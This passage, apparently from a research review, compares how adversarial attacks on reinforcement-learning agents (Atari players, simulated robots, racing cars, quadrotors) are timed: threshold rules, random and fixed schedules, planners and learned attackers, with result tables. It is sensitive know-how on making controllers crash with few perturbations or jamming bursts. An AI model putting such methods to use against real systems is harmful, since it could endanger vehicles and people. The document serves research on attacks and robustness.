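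Tashman and Cherkaoui call the threshold self-tuning and scale-free. If every difference became ten times as large, the threshold would eventually grow tenfold too, and the attacker would select about the same share of steps. But because the window is short, 200 steps with small differences lower the threshold until about a quarter of them qualify, even if none matters. Sun and colleagues compare each step with the whole episode, which reduces this problem but adapts more slowly.

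### Recent sweeps

Sun and colleagues also provide the closest recent counterpart to the early sweeps. Their attacker uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace what the victim sees with a realistic but misleading image. In a driving task, for example, it can remove a pedestrian from the camera view. They tested one version, SHIFT-O, at four frequencies against victims with a defence that tries to reconstruct the true image. The average returns over ten runs were:

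| Task | No attack | ξ = 0.15 | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.50 | Every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | −12.6 | −14.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 22.0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | −184.8 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 28.1 | 22.8 | 19.2 | 20.8 |

The attack with ξ = 0.25 caused 88% as much return loss as the every-step attack in Pong and 90% as much in the driving simulator AirSim. In Freeway it caused only 26% as much, so the damage was roughly proportional to the number of attacks, as expected if many steps each contributed a small loss. In Doom it caused 4% as much, and nearly all the damage appeared between ξ = 0.50 and the every-step attack. The Doom victim may recover when it sees enough true images, but its returns under the every-step attack varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 232.

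The defence does not explain all of these differences. Against an ordinary DQN without it, ξ = 0.25 almost matched the every-step attack in Pong, with a return of −20.8 compared with −21.0. The gap was larger in Freeway (19.6 compared with 1.2) and Doom (55 compared with −354). The 25% figure from 2017 is therefore not a general rule about how many steps an attacker needs.

A second version of the attack, SHIFT-I, replaces the victim's image at every step to keep the deception consistent, and ξ controls only how often it steers the image towards a harmful action. The attack rate is therefore 100% at every setting if it counts every altered observation. SHIFT-I seems much more efficient when only steered images are counted, since it reduced the ordinary DQN's return in Freeway to 6.2 at ξ = 0.25. The same DQN's return was higher, at 12.2, when SHIFT-I steered every image. More frequent steering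 may not always have done more damage partly because SHIFT-I alters every image whatever the value of ξ.

The sweep by Sun and colleagues, like the earlier ones, did not include a comparison with random timing. Other recent benchmarks vary the attack frequency without using the victim's preferences. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) reports that more frequent attacks of the same strength do more damage on a simulated four-legged robot, and Zhang and colleagues compare fixed attack schedules.

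*When Actions Disappear* (2026) includes a random control, although its attacker removes actions from the victim's options instead of changing its observations. In one experiment, the victim played Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, and the attacker could interfere in a limited number of decision states. The attacker ranked states by the value gap multiplied by how often the victim reached them, then removed the action with the highest estimated value. With three states, this reduced the victim's average reward to −0.29, compared with −0.19 for random removal. The reported uncertainties were 0.09 and 0.06, so the difference is only suggestive. Random removal had to cover many more states to do nearly as much damage as targeted removal.

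## Experiments against random and fixed-interval timing

To measure what a timing rule adds, researchers have to compare it with an attack that uses the same perturbations equally often but ignores the victim's state. Suppose a Pong victim normally scores 21, a threshold rule that attacks 25% of steps lowers its score to −15, and random timing at the same rate lowers it to −5. The rule reduces the score by 36 points, but random timing reduces it by 26, so the choice of moments accounts for only 10.

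*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the same principle, that for a given number of attacked steps, the measure that leaves the victim with less reward is the more accurate one. If the number of attacked steps differs, the result is hard to interpret. Tests by He and colleagues compared Kos and Song's rule with Lin and colleagues' rule on four victims in each of six Atari games. When the attacker had full access to the victim, Kos and Song's rule did more damage in 21 of the 24 cases. But the results tables give no attack rates, so that rule may have attacked more often.

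### A value trigger against every tenth frame

Kos and Song compared their rule, which was to attack when the agent's value estimate V(s) exceeded 1.4, with timing that ignored the value estimate but attacked at a similar frequency. They trained an A3C agent on Pong, using single greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, until it played optimally. They then attacked it with untargeted fast gradient sign perturbations of size 0.001.

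The table compares their schedules. The figures are approximate, and those for the every-step and reuse attacks assume an episode of 1,250 frames.

| Schedule | Perturbations computed | Frames altered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 1,250 | 1,250 | Very effective |
| Every tenth frame | 125 | 125 | Not particularly effective |
| Computed every tenth frame, reused in between | 125 | 1,250 | As effective as every step |
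| V(s) above 1.4 | 120 | 120 | Very effective |

In the reuse attack, a perturbation computed for one frame still works on the next nine. Reusing it avoids about 90% of the gradient computations, but the attacker still alters every frame, so reuse doesn't limit exposure. The value trigger reduces both the gradient computations and the number of altered frames, but the attacker has to compute V(s) for every clean frame.

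The trigger did far more damage than attacking every tenth frame, with slightly fewer perturbations. This is good evidence that timing mattered, but it doesn't show that high values were the reason. V(s) tends to change gradually from frame to frame, so the frames above 1.4 probably came in runs. The fixed schedule left nine unperturbed frames between attacks, which gave the victim time to correct a wrong move. Some of the trigger's advantage may therefore have come from attacking several frames in a row, which an attacker could do without knowing V(s).

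Kos and Song don't report how long the episodes lasted under each attack, so the attack rates may have differed more than these counts. They present the damage only in graphs. They tested one game, one training algorithm and one threshold, and call the study a first step.

### Three robot tasks

In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) compared the preference-gap rule with random timing in three simulated tasks. In the first, a jointed arm earns a reward of 0.1 for every step its hand spends at a target. In the second, a vehicle earns 1 for each yellow banana it collects and loses 1 for each blue one. In the third, a small car follows a track using a camera.

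They attacked a DQN and an A3C victim in each task with three kinds of noise: replacing the observation with zeros, blurring the sensor readings with a Gaussian filter, and adding a fast gradient sign perturbation of size 0.3. They ran ten tests and averaged the returns over the three kinds of noise. The rule of Lin and colleagues used β = 0.3, and random timing allowed at most 40 attacks per episode.

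| Task and victim | No attack | Random timing | Lin and colleagues' rule | Reweighted rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In every row, Lin and colleagues' rule caused 1.7 to 4 times as much return loss as random timing, and the reweighted rule caused still more. The differences are clearest for the arm. For the A3C car, the return was 0.8 under random timing and 0.6 under Lin and colleagues' rule, each with a reported spread of 0.2, so that difference could be noise.

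### How the reweighting works

The reweighted rule gives every action a weight, initially equal, and updates the weights as the episode goes on. It comes from the weighted majority algorithm, a method for combining the advice of several experts. Here each action a_i is an "expert" with weight w_i, and after each step the attacker updates:

w_i ← w_i × exp(−η Q(s,a_i)), with η = √(2 ln d / T)

Here d is the number of actions and T the number of steps. For a DQN, the attacker multiplies each weight by exp(−Q(s,a_i)), divides by the total over all actions, and attacks if the highest result minus the lowest exceeds β. Writing out all the earlier updates shows what this measures. At step t, the result for action i is proportional to:

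exp(−[Q(s_t,a_i) + η Σ_{k<t} Q(s_k,a_i)])

The rule therefore adds the current Q-value to a running total of past ones. This total can make the attacker act at moments that don't matter, although Schott and colleagues describe the method as gathering statistics online to select the most sensitive moments. With two actions and T = 1,000, η is about 0.037. If one action's Q-value was 0.2 lower on average over the first 100 steps, the total contributes a difference of about 0.74 after scaling by η. In a state where both actions are equally good, the measure is then 0.36, so an attacker with β = 0.3 attacks even though the ordinary preference gap is 0.

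The minus sign in front of Q also makes the reweighted rule respond more strongly when one action is much worse than the rest. With Q-values of 1, 1 and −1 and equal weights, the reweighted measure is 0.68, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary preference gap at T = 1. This would suit an attacker who can force the worst action, but none of the three kinds of noise is aimed at that action.

Yang and colleagues support the reweighting with a theorem that limits its regret to √(2T ln d), where regret compares the weighted combination of actions with the best single action in hindsight. The theorem doesn't show that the attacker picks harmful moments, so the evidence for the reweighted rule has to come from the experiments.

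### Did the rules attack equally often?

The experiments don't show whether the rules made better use of each attack, because Yang and colleagues report no attack counts for either rule. They take the cap of 40 from Lin and colleagues and call it H. In Lin and colleagues' paper, however, H is the number of steps over which a different attack lures the victim to a chosen state, not a limit on timed attacks.

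In the arm experiment, random timing lowered the DQN victim's return by 7.4, or about 0.19 per attack if it used all 40 attacks. If losses added up, about 135 random attacks would cause the same loss of 25.0 as Lin and colleagues' rule. In a 1,000-step episode, that is an attack rate of 13.5%, compared with the 25% average that Lin and colleagues reported for Atari games.

The two rules may also have attacked at different rates. For A3C victims, the reweighted rule multiplies each action probability by its weight. With four actions and equal weights that sum to 1, the measure cannot exceed 0.25, so an attacker with β = 0.3 could not attack at the start of an episode. Using the same β for both rules would therefore not equalise the number of attacks.

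Kos and Song nearly matched the number of attacks across schedules, but they tested only the state-value trigger, on one victim. Yang and colleagues tested the preference gap on six victims but didn't show that the number of attacks matched. Together, the studies make it likely that using the victim's state to time attacks works better than the particular random and fixed-interval schedules tested, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right moments.

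### Random timing in blocks

A better control would match the pattern of the attacks as well as their number. The researcher would record the length of each run of consecutive attacks under the timing rule, then place runs of the same lengths at random points in new episodes.

Suppose an attacker makes 120 attacks in 1,250 steps, in 20 blocks of six. Suppose also that the victim loses a point only if at least three consecutive attacks fall within the six decisive steps before the ball arrives. The chance of this for any one point depends heavily on the schedule:

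| Schedule | Chance of losing the point |
| --- | --- |
| Every tenth step | 0% |
| 120 separate steps at random | 0.3% |
| 20 blocks of six at random | 11% |
| A rule that always attacks the decisive steps | 100% |

A researcher who compared the rule only with scattered attacks would credit it with the rise from 0.3% to 11%, which random blocks achieve without any knowledge of the game. The rule in this example is still far better than random blocks, but a mediocre rule might not be.

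Research on jamming gives a mathematical reason to expect blocks to matter. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, study an attacker who blocks a controller's commands, so that the machine keeps repeating the last one it received. Let D measure how far the machine is from balance. After N jammed steps, with unjammed intervals of lengths τ_j in between, they show that:

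D ≤ D_0 × G^(2N) × Π_j exp(−λτ_j)

G, which is greater than 1, limits how fast the machine can drift during a jammed step, and λ describes how quickly the controller restores balance. Each unjammed interval shrinks the right side, so for a fixed N the bound is largest when all the jamming comes in one block. Because this is only an upper bound on the harm, it does not prove that a single block always does the most damage.

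Haroon and colleagues' experiments also show that fixed-interval timing is not a neutral control. Regular bursts of jamming toppled a simulated pendulum balanced by a conventional controller in only 3% of episodes, compared with 87% for an attacker that started jamming when a one-step prediction showed the pendulum moving away from balance. Against two of the four quadrotor controllers, however, the regular bursts needed less jamming time per crash than either this attacker or a trained one. They attribute this to the bursts coinciding by chance with those controllers' command updates. Randomising the bursts' starting points would guard against such coincidences.

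Research on explaining agents' behaviour already uses tests based on blocks of time steps. *RICE* (2024) scores a method for finding critical steps by randomising the victim's actions in the window that the method rates most important. The score is log(d/d_max) − log(l/L), where d is the change in reward, l is the length of the window and L is the length of the episode, so it favours large changes from short windows. One baseline picks the critical state at random.

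Grushin and colleagues define a similar measure, true criticality, as the expected drop in discounted return if the victim takes n random actions in a row from step t and then follows its policy again. They estimate it by replaying the game from the same point many times. A researcher could use it to compare the blocks a timing rule selects with random blocks of the same length. This comparison requires no perturbations, so weak perturbations could not make good timing look ineffective.

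They also provide some evidence for the preference gap. They adapted the measure of Lin and colleagues to estimate how many consecutive random actions a victim could tolerate before losing more than a set amount. For an A3C agent in Beam Rider, the 5% of steps with the lowest tolerance contained 47% of the agent's losses, whereas a random 5% would contain about 5%. The measure therefore identified dangerous moments much better than chance, but because these losses occurred in ordinary play, the result doesn't show how much damage an attack at those moments would do.

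Comparing rules at equal frequency also has a limitation. Grushin and colleagues point out that such tests penalise a measure for selecting harmless steps but tend to ignore the critical steps it misses. A rule could easily beat random timing and still miss most of a victim's weak points.

### Fixed schedules in recent benchmarks

Fixed intervals remain in use. *Robust Gymnasium* attacks its four-legged robot every 50 or 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of agents with learned models, ARB4WM, attacks every second, fourth or sixth frame, or only the first or second half of an episode. Three of these schedules (every second frame, the first half and the second half) perturb half the frames, so their timing can be compared at equal frequency.

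The table averages the scores of the four agents on four control tasks. A score of 1 would mean perfect performance at every perturbation size tested. The "targeted" perturbations are designed to create a conflict between what the agent infers from the image and what its learned model predicted.

| Schedule | Frames attacked | Targeted perturbation | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every frame | 100% | 0.553 | 0.890 |
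| First half | 50% | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.804 | 0.931 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.954 | 0.959 |

At the same attack frequency, early attacks did the most damage to all four agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' memory, which carries an estimate of the situation from one frame to the next, so an early error can persist after the attack stops. An early mistake also has more of the episode left to affect.

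Attacking the second half, which is one long block, did slightly less damage on average than attacking every second frame. Consecutive attacks are therefore not always better, and a control that matched only block lengths could still give misleading results. If a rule tends to attack early, the random blocks should fall early just as often.

These schedules ignore what the agent is doing, so the benchmark cannot show whether a threshold rule would do better, but it does provide a demanding test for one. Attacking every fourth frame barely hurt these agents, so if a threshold rule did serious damage with the same perturbations at a 25% attack rate, attack frequency alone could not explain the damage.

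## Experiments against planned and learned timing

A threshold rule can beat random timing and still miss better times to attack. To find out how much it misses, researchers compare it with attackers that look further ahead. A planning attacker trains a model to predict the next state, simulates several possible attacks at each step, and carries one out if the predicted harm is large enough. A learned attacker is a second agent that plays many episodes against the victim and earns more reward the worse the victim does.

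Learned attackers can also use information that a threshold rule ignores. The attacker in *Less is More* receives the number of attacks it has left and the action the victim is about to take, as well as the state. It can therefore learn to save its last attack for a better moment.

Learned attackers may fall short of the best possible timing. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which also attacks driving agents, argues that capping the number of attacks restricts the attacker's exploration during training, which makes good attacks harder to learn, especially when rewards are rare. If a threshold rule matches a learned attacker, the rule may be good or the attacker may be poorly trained. The comparison is more informative when the rule does much worse, because then we know a better attack exists.

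### Pong and Breakout

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the most direct comparison. It tested a planner, a learned attacker and the preference-gap rule on A3C victims, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

The planner considers two consecutive attacks at a time. For each pair of actions that it could force, it predicts the state two steps later and computes:

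D = |T(s′) − T(s)|

Here s′ is the predicted state with the attack and s is the predicted state without it. T measures danger as the distance between the ball and the paddle, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the player's edge. The planner attacks if D exceeds a threshold Δ. At each step, the learned attacker outputs a target action and a number, and it attacks if the number is above 0.5 and it has attacks left. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward.

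The table gives the number of attacks that each method needed to defeat the victim.

| Timing | Pong | Breakout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference gap | 6 (9.0% of steps) | 5 (4.5% of steps) |
| Learned | 3 | 3 |
| Planned | 2 | 2 |

If six attacks are 9.0% of the steps, the episode has about 67 steps, whereas Kos and Song's Pong games lasted about 1,250 frames. The paper counts the learned attacker's steps per "life cycle", so these figures probably refer to one point or one life. Winning all 21 points of a Pong game would then take about 42 planned attacks, or 126 attacks timed by the preference gap.

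In the paper's own test of the rule, the planner needed a third as many attacks as the rule in Pong and two fifths as many in Breakout. This is a fairer comparison than the one in the paper's introduction, which compares the paper's one or two attacks with the 25% attack rate from Lin and colleagues' sweep and makes the improvement look much larger.

The researchers also plotted the preference gap and the planner's danger score over the same trajectory in each game. The two scores rose and fell at similar times, so the rule apparently found the right part of the rally but used more attacks there than the planner did. This could happen if the gap stays above β for six frames when two consecutive wrong moves would lose the point. In that case, a limit of two attacks per approach might remove much of the difference.

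The planner may also have benefited from choosing better actions. It picks the pair of moves that takes the paddle away from the ball, whereas Lin and colleagues' attacker forces the least preferred action at each step it attacks. Forcing the least preferred action at the moments the planner chose would separate the effect of timing from the effect of action choice, but the paper does not include this test.

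Even with planning, the threshold Δ still has to be tuned. The two-step attack worked well with Δ between 9 and 56 in Pong, and between 23 and 43 in Breakout. The planner accepted attacks that hardly changed the outcome when Δ was lower, and had trouble finding any moment that qualified when it was higher.

### A racing car on a straight and near a corner

The difference was much larger in TORCS, a car racing simulator. The main victim there chose its steering angle from a continuous range, so the researchers trained a separate A3C victim with seven steering settings for this comparison. An attacker using the preference gap needed about 80 attacks in a 400-step episode to match what the planner achieved with one.

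A trace of both scores shows why. The preference gap was high from about step 65 to 95, when the car was on a straight. The planner's danger score was high from about step 105 to 135, when the car was near a corner. The car is less stable there, so one wrong turn of the wheel can cause a collision. On the straight, the victim strongly preferred one steering setting, but it had room to correct a mistake.

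*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the strong preference to the higher reward available on the straight. The reward at each step is:

r = v cos α − v d

Here v is the car's speed, α is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the track's centre line. A steering error therefore reduces the reward more at high speed. For example, drifting 0.05 from the centre line reduces the reward by 3 per step at a speed of 60, but only by 1.5 at a speed of 30.

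This explanation is incomplete, because the value of an action includes all the reward that follows. Suppose a crash in the corner ends an episode in which the victim would have earned 40 per step for another 250 steps. With γ = 0.99, the victim loses about 3,700 in discounted reward, far more than it would lose from a brief drift on the straight. An attacker with accurate Q-values would therefore have chosen the corner. The trace is evidence against using this victim's action probabilities to measure how much reward is at stake, but not against using the value gap.

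Two weaknesses of the preference gap could produce the same trace. First, the gap may be larger on the straight because the victim has had more practice there. Second, two neighbouring steering settings may work about equally well in the corner, so the victim may split its probability between them. If it gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.46, the gap cannot exceed 0.48. An attacker with β = 0.5 then skips the corner, but attacks on the straight if one setting has a probability of 0.95 there.

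Either weakness would also help explain the 80 attacks. To attack at the corner, the attacker has to lower β, but then every step with a stronger preference also qualifies for attack, including those on the straight.

The trace covers one drive by one victim, so it cannot show how often an attacker using the preference gap would be misled in this way. The planner also chose which way to steer, so better timing may not explain the whole difference between 80 attacks and one. Still, this is the clearest published example of an attacker wasting perturbations because the victim was confident in situations where mistakes did little harm.

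### What the planner needs to know

The planner needed a hand-designed measure of danger for each task, such as the car's distance from the centre of the road in TORCS. The researchers tried using predicted reward instead, which would have worked for any task, but the predictions became less accurate further into the future.

A hand-made measure can mislead the planner. D is an absolute difference, so an attack that greatly reduces the danger also gives a large D. Suppose the car is about to drift 0.90 from the centre and a forced turn would bring it back to 0.05. D is then 0.85. This exceeds 0.82, roughly the most effective Δ in TORCS, so the planner could carry out an attack that rescues the car. The attacker could avoid this by removing the absolute value and requiring the danger to increase.

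The planner also needs far more data and computation than the preference-gap rule. The researchers trained its prediction models on about 20 million frames from the victims' training. For the Atari games, the models predicted the contents of the console's memory, because the image does not directly give the ball's position. In TORCS, the planner tried 200 steering angles at every step and predicted three steps ahead for each. This takes about 600 predictions, whereas the preference gap takes a single network pass.

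Even with all this, the planner's predictions correctly identified the critical moments only 81.5% of the time when the researchers tested them in the simulator against the victim with continuous steering.

The learned attacker doesn't need a measure of danger, but it must train against the victim. It can also attack robots with continuous actions. It sharply reduced the return of a simulated Hopper with one attack, an inverted pendulum with two, a Walker2d with three and a HalfCheetah with five.

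### A score for damage and restraint

Li and colleagues compared the preference gap with a learned attacker on DQN victims in five Atari games. Their learned attacker decides only whether to attack, and a standard method computes the perturbation. They tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps, and the Carlini-Wagner method. Each result averages three tests.

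Instead of reporting only the return, they gave each attack a score:

score = ½ × (success rate − attack rate) + ½ × (R_max − R) / (R_max − R_min)

The success rate is the share of perturbations that change the victim's action. R is the victim's return under attack, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest returns.

Each cell in the table gives the scores for uniform timing, the preference gap and the learned attacker, in that order. Higher scores are better for the attacker.

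| Game | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 0.77 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.04 / 0.07 / 0.15 |
| Seaquest | 0.67 / 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.54 / 0.62 / 0.69 |
| Boxing | 0.66 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.37 / 0.46 / 0.51 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.64 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.40 / 0.56 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.70 / 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.47 / 0.54 |

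The preference gap beat uniform timing in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing with every perturbation method, and lost to it in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby with every method. This suggests that the result depends more on the game than on the perturbation method.

The meaning of "uniform" is unclear here. Li and colleagues credit the uniform attack to Huang and colleagues, who perturbed every step. But an every-step attack has an attack rate of 1, so the first half of its score cannot be above zero and its total cannot exceed 0.5. Most of the uniform scores are higher than that. To score 0.81, as in Pong with PGD, an attacker can perturb at most about 40% of steps, even if every perturbation succeeds and the victim gets the lowest possible return.

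The uniform attacker may therefore have spread a smaller number of attacks evenly or at random over the episode. If so, the preference gap's two losses are stronger evidence against it, because it lost to an attacker that ignored the victim's state. Li and colleagues do not report the attack rates behind these scores or the value of β, so a different threshold might have reversed the result.

### What the score rewards

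An attacker can get a high score without doing much damage. Suppose an attacker changes one action in a long game and the victim still gets the highest possible return. The success rate is 1, the attack rate is almost zero and the damage is zero, so the score is about 0.5. An attacker that changes every action and reduces the victim to the lowest possible return also scores 0.5.

The score also sets a fixed trade-off between attacking less often and doing more damage. In Pong, where returns range from −21 to 21, cutting the attack rate from 25% to 5% raises the score by 0.1, as much as lowering the victim's return by another 8.4 points. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two attacks that changed the victim's action each time they were applied. The first perturbed 56% of steps and left the victim with −9.38 points, for a score of 0.58. The second perturbed 15% and left it with −8.69 points,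 for a score of 0.78.

This may be a reasonable tradeoff for an attacker who wants to avoid detection, but it makes the preference gap's worse results in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby hard to interpret. Attacks timed by the preference gap may have done less damage in those games, or the rule may have selected more steps. It may also have selected steps at which the victim's action was harder to change, since a perturbation can be more likely to fail when the victim strongly prefers one action.

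An attacker would score better with the opposite, stealthy rule of attacking when the variance of the Q-values is low. If the actions are also easier to change in such states, the attacker could score close to 0.5 while hardly affecting the return.

The very low Carlini-Wagner scores in Pong are surprising, because *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a 100% success rate for this method. Li and colleagues suggest that its small perturbations made it difficult for their attacker to learn, but uniform timing and the preference gap involve no learning and still scored only 0.04 and 0.07. More likely, the perturbations, as Li and colleagues configured them, seldom changed the victim's action, which would limit the damage under any timing rule.

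The learned attacker did at least as well as both other attackers in every case but one, where it fell short by 0.01. Li and colleagues trained it to maximise the same score they used for the comparison, which gave it an advantage.

The learned attacker lost that advantage when it was used in a new game. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 in Pong, compared with 0.98 for one trained on Pong. In each of the five games, the preference gap with PGD scored higher than every attacker trained on a different game. Its margin over the best transferred attacker ranged from small in Fishing Derby (0.66 against 0.64) to large in Pong (0.87 against 0.54). The preference-gap rule needs at most a new threshold for each game, whereas a learned attacker has to be retrained.

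Changing the perturbation method mattered less. In Seaquest, attackers trained with any of the three methods scored between 0.64 and 0.81, whichever of the three they were then combined with. This suggests that good moments to attack depend largely on the game and the victim.

### Better perturbations at every step

With the Advantage-based Temporal Attack, He and colleagues improved the perturbations instead of the timing. The attack perturbs every step, using a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to generate each perturbation from earlier states, actions and perturbations. They trained the transformer on 40,000 recorded trajectories. A fifth of these came from attacks timed by the preference gap, and another fifth from attacks timed by Kos and Song's value trigger.

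The table gives the range of average returns for four victims, trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO (an older relative of PPO) and PPO. "Full access" means that the attacker could use the victim's network. Without full access, the attacker prepared the attack on substitute policies.

| Attack | Breakout, full access | Breakout, substitute | Pong, full access | Pong, substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
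| None | 356 to 427 | 356 to 427 | 19.8 to 21.0 | 19.8 to 21.0 |
| FGSM at every step | 34 to 41 | 118 to 130 | −20.5 to −19.6 | 18.4 to 20.3 |
| Value trigger | 31 to 39 | 88 to 95 | −19.4 to −15.4 | 18.0 to 20.2 |
| Preference gap | 44 to 58 | 68 to 70 | −17.9 to −10.8 | 18.1 to 20.0 |
| He and colleagues' attack | 6 to 8 | 20 to 28 | −21.0 to −19.9 | −19.0 to −16.1 |

He and colleagues' attack did far more damage than the preference gap, but the two attacks differ in both frequency and perturbation, so this comparison is weak evidence about timing. Comparing the preference gap with every-step FGSM is more useful, since He and colleagues class both as gradient-based attacks. With full access, the preference gap caused 93% to 99% as much return loss as every-step FGSM in Breakout, and 77% to 94% as much in Pong. Without the attack rates, however, the number of perturbations it saved is unknown.

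With substitute policies in Pong, the preference-gap attack, the value-trigger attack and every-step FGSM all failed almost completely, while He and colleagues' attack still reduced the victims' returns to between −19.0 and −16.1. Since FGSM failed even when applied at every step, the weak point was the perturbation. The same pattern appeared against Pong victims trained to resist attacks. Their returns stayed at 15 to 20 under the preference-gap attack and 16 to 19 under every-step FGSM, but fell to between −12 and −8 under He and colleagues' attack.

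The Breakout results with substitute policies are harder to explain. Attacks timed by the preference gap did more damage than every-step FGSM, even though the every-step attacker also perturbs all the steps the rule would select. Some of the extra perturbations may have helped the victim policies, or the attacks may have had different settings.

He and colleagues also ran detectors on 1,000 perturbed images from each attack, which provides some evidence on whether attacking fewer frames helps avoid detection. In Pong, one detector recognised 69% of the images from the preference-gap attack and 45% of those from the new attack. In a game of 1,250 frames, the preference-gap attack would trigger about 215 correct alarms if it perturbed a quarter of the frames. The new attack perturbs every frame and would trigger about 560, even though each of its images is harder to detect.

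Timing also saves less computation when each perturbation is quick to compute. In Pong, the new attack took 1.56 milliseconds per perturbation, while the preference-gap attack took 13.4, which presumably includes checking the steps it skipped. Over 1,250 frames, perturbing every frame with the new attack would take about 2.0 seconds, compared with about 4.2 seconds for perturbing a quarter of them with the preference-gap attack.

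An attacker can learn both the perturbations and when to apply them. In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a trained attacker switched its image perturbations on and off. Over five training runs, it performed comparably to an attack that was always on.

### When waiting gains little

Jamming tests timing more cleanly because the attacker doesn't have to design a perturbation. Haroon and colleagues compared their trained jammer with regular bursts and with the rule that starts jamming when a one-step prediction shows the machine moving away from balance. They did not test the preference gap or a state-value trigger, but those rules, like the one-step rule, are applied moment by moment, without a planned sequence of attacks.

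The table gives the results against conventional controllers. The jamming times are averages over the episodes that ended in a crash.

| System | One-step rule | Learned attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 1.08 s, 87% crashed | 1.14 s, 100% crashed |
| Pole on a cart | 0.89 s, 95% crashed | 0.88 s, 100% crashed |
| Quadrotor | 2.07 s, 58% crashed | 0.76 s, 100% crashed |

On the pendulum and pole tasks, the learned attacker jammed continuously from the first step of every episode. It was more reliable than the one-step rule but saved almost no jamming time. These systems fall over by themselves once the controller loses contact with them, so waiting had little benefit.

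The quadrotor can crash by tilting too far or leaving its permitted horizontal or vertical range. The learned attacker usually waited one step and split its jamming into 1.8 blocks on average. The one-step rule started immediately and jammed in a single block, so the learned attacker's advantage came from how it arranged its attacks over several steps.

The value of waiting also depended on the controller. One controller for the pole had learned to send commands only about three times per second. In an example episode, the learned attacker let the pole drift for about 0.24 seconds and then toppled it with one burst. On average, it needed 0.40 seconds of jamming against this controller, compared with 0.61 for regular bursts and 0.91 for the one-step rule. Against the conventional controller for the same pole, the one-step rule needed almost exactly as much jamming as the learned attacker.
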